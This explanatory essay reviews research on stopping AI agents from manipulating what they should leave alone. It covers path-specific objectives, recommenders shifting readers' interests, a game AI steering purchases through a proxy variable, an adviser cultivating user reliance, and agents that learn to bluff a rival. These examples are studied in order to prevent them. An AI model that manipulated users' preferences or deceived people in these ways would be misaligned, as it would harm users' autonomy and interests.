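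Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs follow the same pattern. For example, a design that judges future outcomes by the current reward function treats that function as the delicate variable and holds it fixed.

They also give an example in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes her into the river and collects 10. If the agent is scored as if she stayed on the path, the short way never works, so it goes the long way and earns 1. If she falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. An agent that sometimes acted at random, and so sometimes pushed her in by accident, averaged 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think it is often desirable for an agent to adapt to such changes. But the agent is indifferent to where she is, so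 it also has no reason to pull her out.

### Choosing the default

The paper offers three ways to set the delicate variable. The most principled is to predict how it would change under a trusted policy. If designers can't simulate that, they can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freeze it at its current value. In all three cases, the values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to control the variable.

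The choice of default can change what the agent does. In the zoo example, a recommender scored with the reader's opinions frozen at the start would show five cat posts, while one scored with the predicted change in those opinions would show one cat post and four panda posts. A bad default can also make the effects of manipulation count as natural. If the default were an existing recommender that already makes readers fond of pandas, the new recommender could score higher because of that fondness.

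Freezing opinions also creates a problem that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls lock-in. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If its score keeps using those preferences, the chatbot will keep encouraging the patterns, even though Charlie might have come to question them. Predicting how he would have changed without the chatbot avoids this, but then the chatbot gets no credit for helping him change more than he would have alone.

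### A test on the simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on the simulated news service in which selection between recommenders had favoured those that changed their users. They ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each.

They treated users' interests as delicate but considered it fair to influence users' loyalty, since a service should be able to win loyalty by giving good recommendations. The selection score then measured how well each recommender would have done if interests had followed a default. One version froze interests at their starting values, and another simulated how they would have changed under random recommendations. In a third, each user's favourite topic became slightly more attractive at every step.

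All three versions slowed the change in users' interests compared with ordinary selection, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The earlier remedy, moving recommenders between copies of the service, also slowed the change at first, but it did this by slowing learning. The recommenders eventually became more accurate and changed interests more.

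People's interests still drifted under every version of the new method, and even under a random recommender, because every recommendation in this simulation strengthens interest in its topic. An accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, so it changes their interests faster, whether or not its score rewards the change.

### Harm without an incentive

Removing an incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to change it for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box. Pressing it in the right places opens it easily, but fumbling with it or using it as a hammer will not. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people can think critically and are influenced from many directions.

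That seems optimistic for recommenders. The posts that most interest a reader, given her current views, may also be the ones that would radicalize her. If so, a recommender that only tries to interest her will radicalize her as a side effect. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that many common recommendation algorithms assume that tastes never change, and analyses how those algorithms change users' tastes anyway. Nobody has a general way to prove that a variable is stable, although one bad outcome is enough to show that it isn't.

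An agent can even change someone's preferences by acting to satisfy their original ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI assistant scored by his original preferences will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even as he comes to rate each further step at −10. The assistant gets no credit for changing his preferences, but it does get credit for his living as a poet, and living that way changes them.

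Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive to influence him, because every optimal policy changes his preferences compared with doing nothing. This is close to Carey's impact incentive, which covers side effects. Everitt and colleagues would say there is no control incentive on his preferences. The two groups define incentives differently, and both could accept that the assistant has a reason to make him a poet but no reason to make him dislike it.

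### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

The assistant's model is correct in the poet's case, but Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman describe how an agent may keep manipulating someone because its model confuses two variables.

Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. The game's AI chooses an opponent for each new player and gets a higher score if the player then buys something expensive. It can match her with a strong opponent who carries a plain longsword or one who carries a flashy mace. The two weapons are equally good, but a player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it. The designers want to remove the AI's incentive to change her ranking of the weapons, so they score it on what she would have bought with her original ranking.

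The difficulty is that the match also teaches her how to fight. If she faces the longsword, she learns about swords, and if she faces the mace, she learns about maces. Suppose the longsword costs $5 and the mace $20. The AI's records fit two explanations of what players buy:

| Ranking of the weapons | Skill learned | Ever observed? | Purchase if ranking decides | Purchase if skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
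| Equal | Sword | Yes | $5 | $5 |
| Mace overrated | Mace | Yes | $20 | $20 |
| Equal | Mace | Never | $5 | $20 |

The redesigned score for a mace opponent depends on the case in the bottom row, which never happens. If the AI has learned that ranking decides, both opponents score $5 and it has no reason to prefer the mace. If it has learned that skill decides, the mace opponent scores $20 and the AI behaves as it did before the redesign. In that second case, skill acts as a stand-in for the ranking. Armstrong and Gorman expect such problems whenever the protected variable and some other influence on the score carry information about each other.

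A few unusual players might fill the bottom row, but they could mislead the AI too. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who rates the weapons equally and buys the mace for its looks. The AI might then choose opponents for everyone based on what this artist would do.

In the comments, one of the researchers behind the redesign agreed that an agent can still influence a variable it has no incentive to control, especially when that variable is statistically linked to the score. He said that the control incentive still identifies what an agent would pursue as a means, and that his group had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this distinction clear. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than an ordinary side effect, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The researcher accepted that there might be subtleties. Carey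 and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a missing incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy. Farquhar and colleagues later cited the objection as one reason to require stability, and left such systematic side effects for future work.

The theorem still holds despite this objection, since the diagram still has no path through the ranking. But it protects players much less than it seems to, because training may produce the same matches in another way. The designers could treat skill the same way as the ranking, as a commenter suggested, and do the same for any other stand-in they find. Each addition would leave the AI with fewer ways to earn money, and the commenter notes that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

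### Effects that no experiment can isolate

The designers of the game could try to separate ranking from skill by experiment, for instance by teaching some players to use a mace before they meet any opponent. But experiments generally aren't enough for effects that unfold over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues apply a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, who proved that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect if the action changes some variable that then affects the score along both a path that counts and one that doesn't.

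In the panda example, reading the first post is such a variable. It keeps the reader on the site to see the second link, and it also changes her opinions, but only the first effect should count. The score therefore depends on what she would do at the second link if she had read the first post but still had the opinions of someone who hadn't. No experiment can put her in both conditions. The prediction of 0.66 clicks for the panda series assumes that she would again click with probability 0.4, like a new arrival. That assumption could be wrong, because real readers who click one panda post are probably already fonder of pandas than average.

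In a simulation, designers can work out what a variable would have been if the agent had left it alone, because they know every function and can rerun the simulation with the same chance terms. Elsewhere they need further assumptions, a causal graph, a way to observe the delicate variable, and a moral judgement about which variables deserve protection. Beliefs are particularly hard to observe. A poor estimate of the variable doesn't restore the causal path from the agent's action through the variable to its score, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on that action. But the agent may then serve an imaginary reader who is very different from the real one.

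### Penalties and limits on change

Designers could instead penalize the agent for changing the variable. As with the heat of the packing bench, this would cover side effects but give the agent a reason to hold the variable at its baseline. If a recommender loses points as a reader's opinions move away from where they started, and a friend changes the reader's mind, the recommender has a reason to change it back. A path-specific objective doesn't give the recommender that reason, but it doesn't give it a reason to be careful either. The agent looking for ice cream would at least pull the person out of the river if it lost points for every moment she spent there.

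Another option is to limit how much change the agent may cause. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy, then setting one limit on the total shift and another on the shift in any single step. These limits would restrict accidental as well as deliberate influence, but an agent that gains from influence would still have a reason to use whatever influence they allow.

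*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a simple model of an AI adviser whose user gives the same answer more approval once she relies on it. The adviser therefore gains by cultivating her reliance. It eventually stops, but the more patient it is, meaning the more weight it gives to future approval, the later it stops. With a patience of 0.6 its influence reaches 1/3, with 0.9 it reaches 8/9, and with 0.99 it reaches about 0.99, close to that of an agent that acts directly. A cap that leaves any room for more reliance doesn't remove the incentive to cultivate it. A path-specific objective would remove that incentive by scoring the adviser as if her reliance had stayed at its default. A designer might reasonably use both, with the cap to limit side effects.

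### Losing helpful influence

All these measures treat influence as something to avoid, but a tutor or a doctor's assistant is useful because it changes what people believe. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows the drawback of avoiding influence in two small games. In one, an agent that is secretly strong or weak either defends or retreats, and a rival who sees the move decides whether to attack. The agent earns 2 points if the rival doesn't attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The agent is strong 90% of the time, and the rival attacks only if the agent retreats.

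With ordinary training, a weak agent bluffed by defending, which earned it 2 points, while an honest retreat earned 1. A path-specific objective ignored the agent's effect on the rival's decision and rewarded it only for the suitable move, with 1 point, so the agent learned to be honest.

In the other game, an agent tells a partner which of three numbers to bet on, and it can earn points only through the partner's bet. When the agent was scored as if its message had not affected the partner, every message scored the same, so the agent learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got honest and useful messages with a different method, which checked each new policy during training and rejected any that deceived the partner. The check tried every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small but may not be in realistic ones. It also needed a starting policy already known to be safe.
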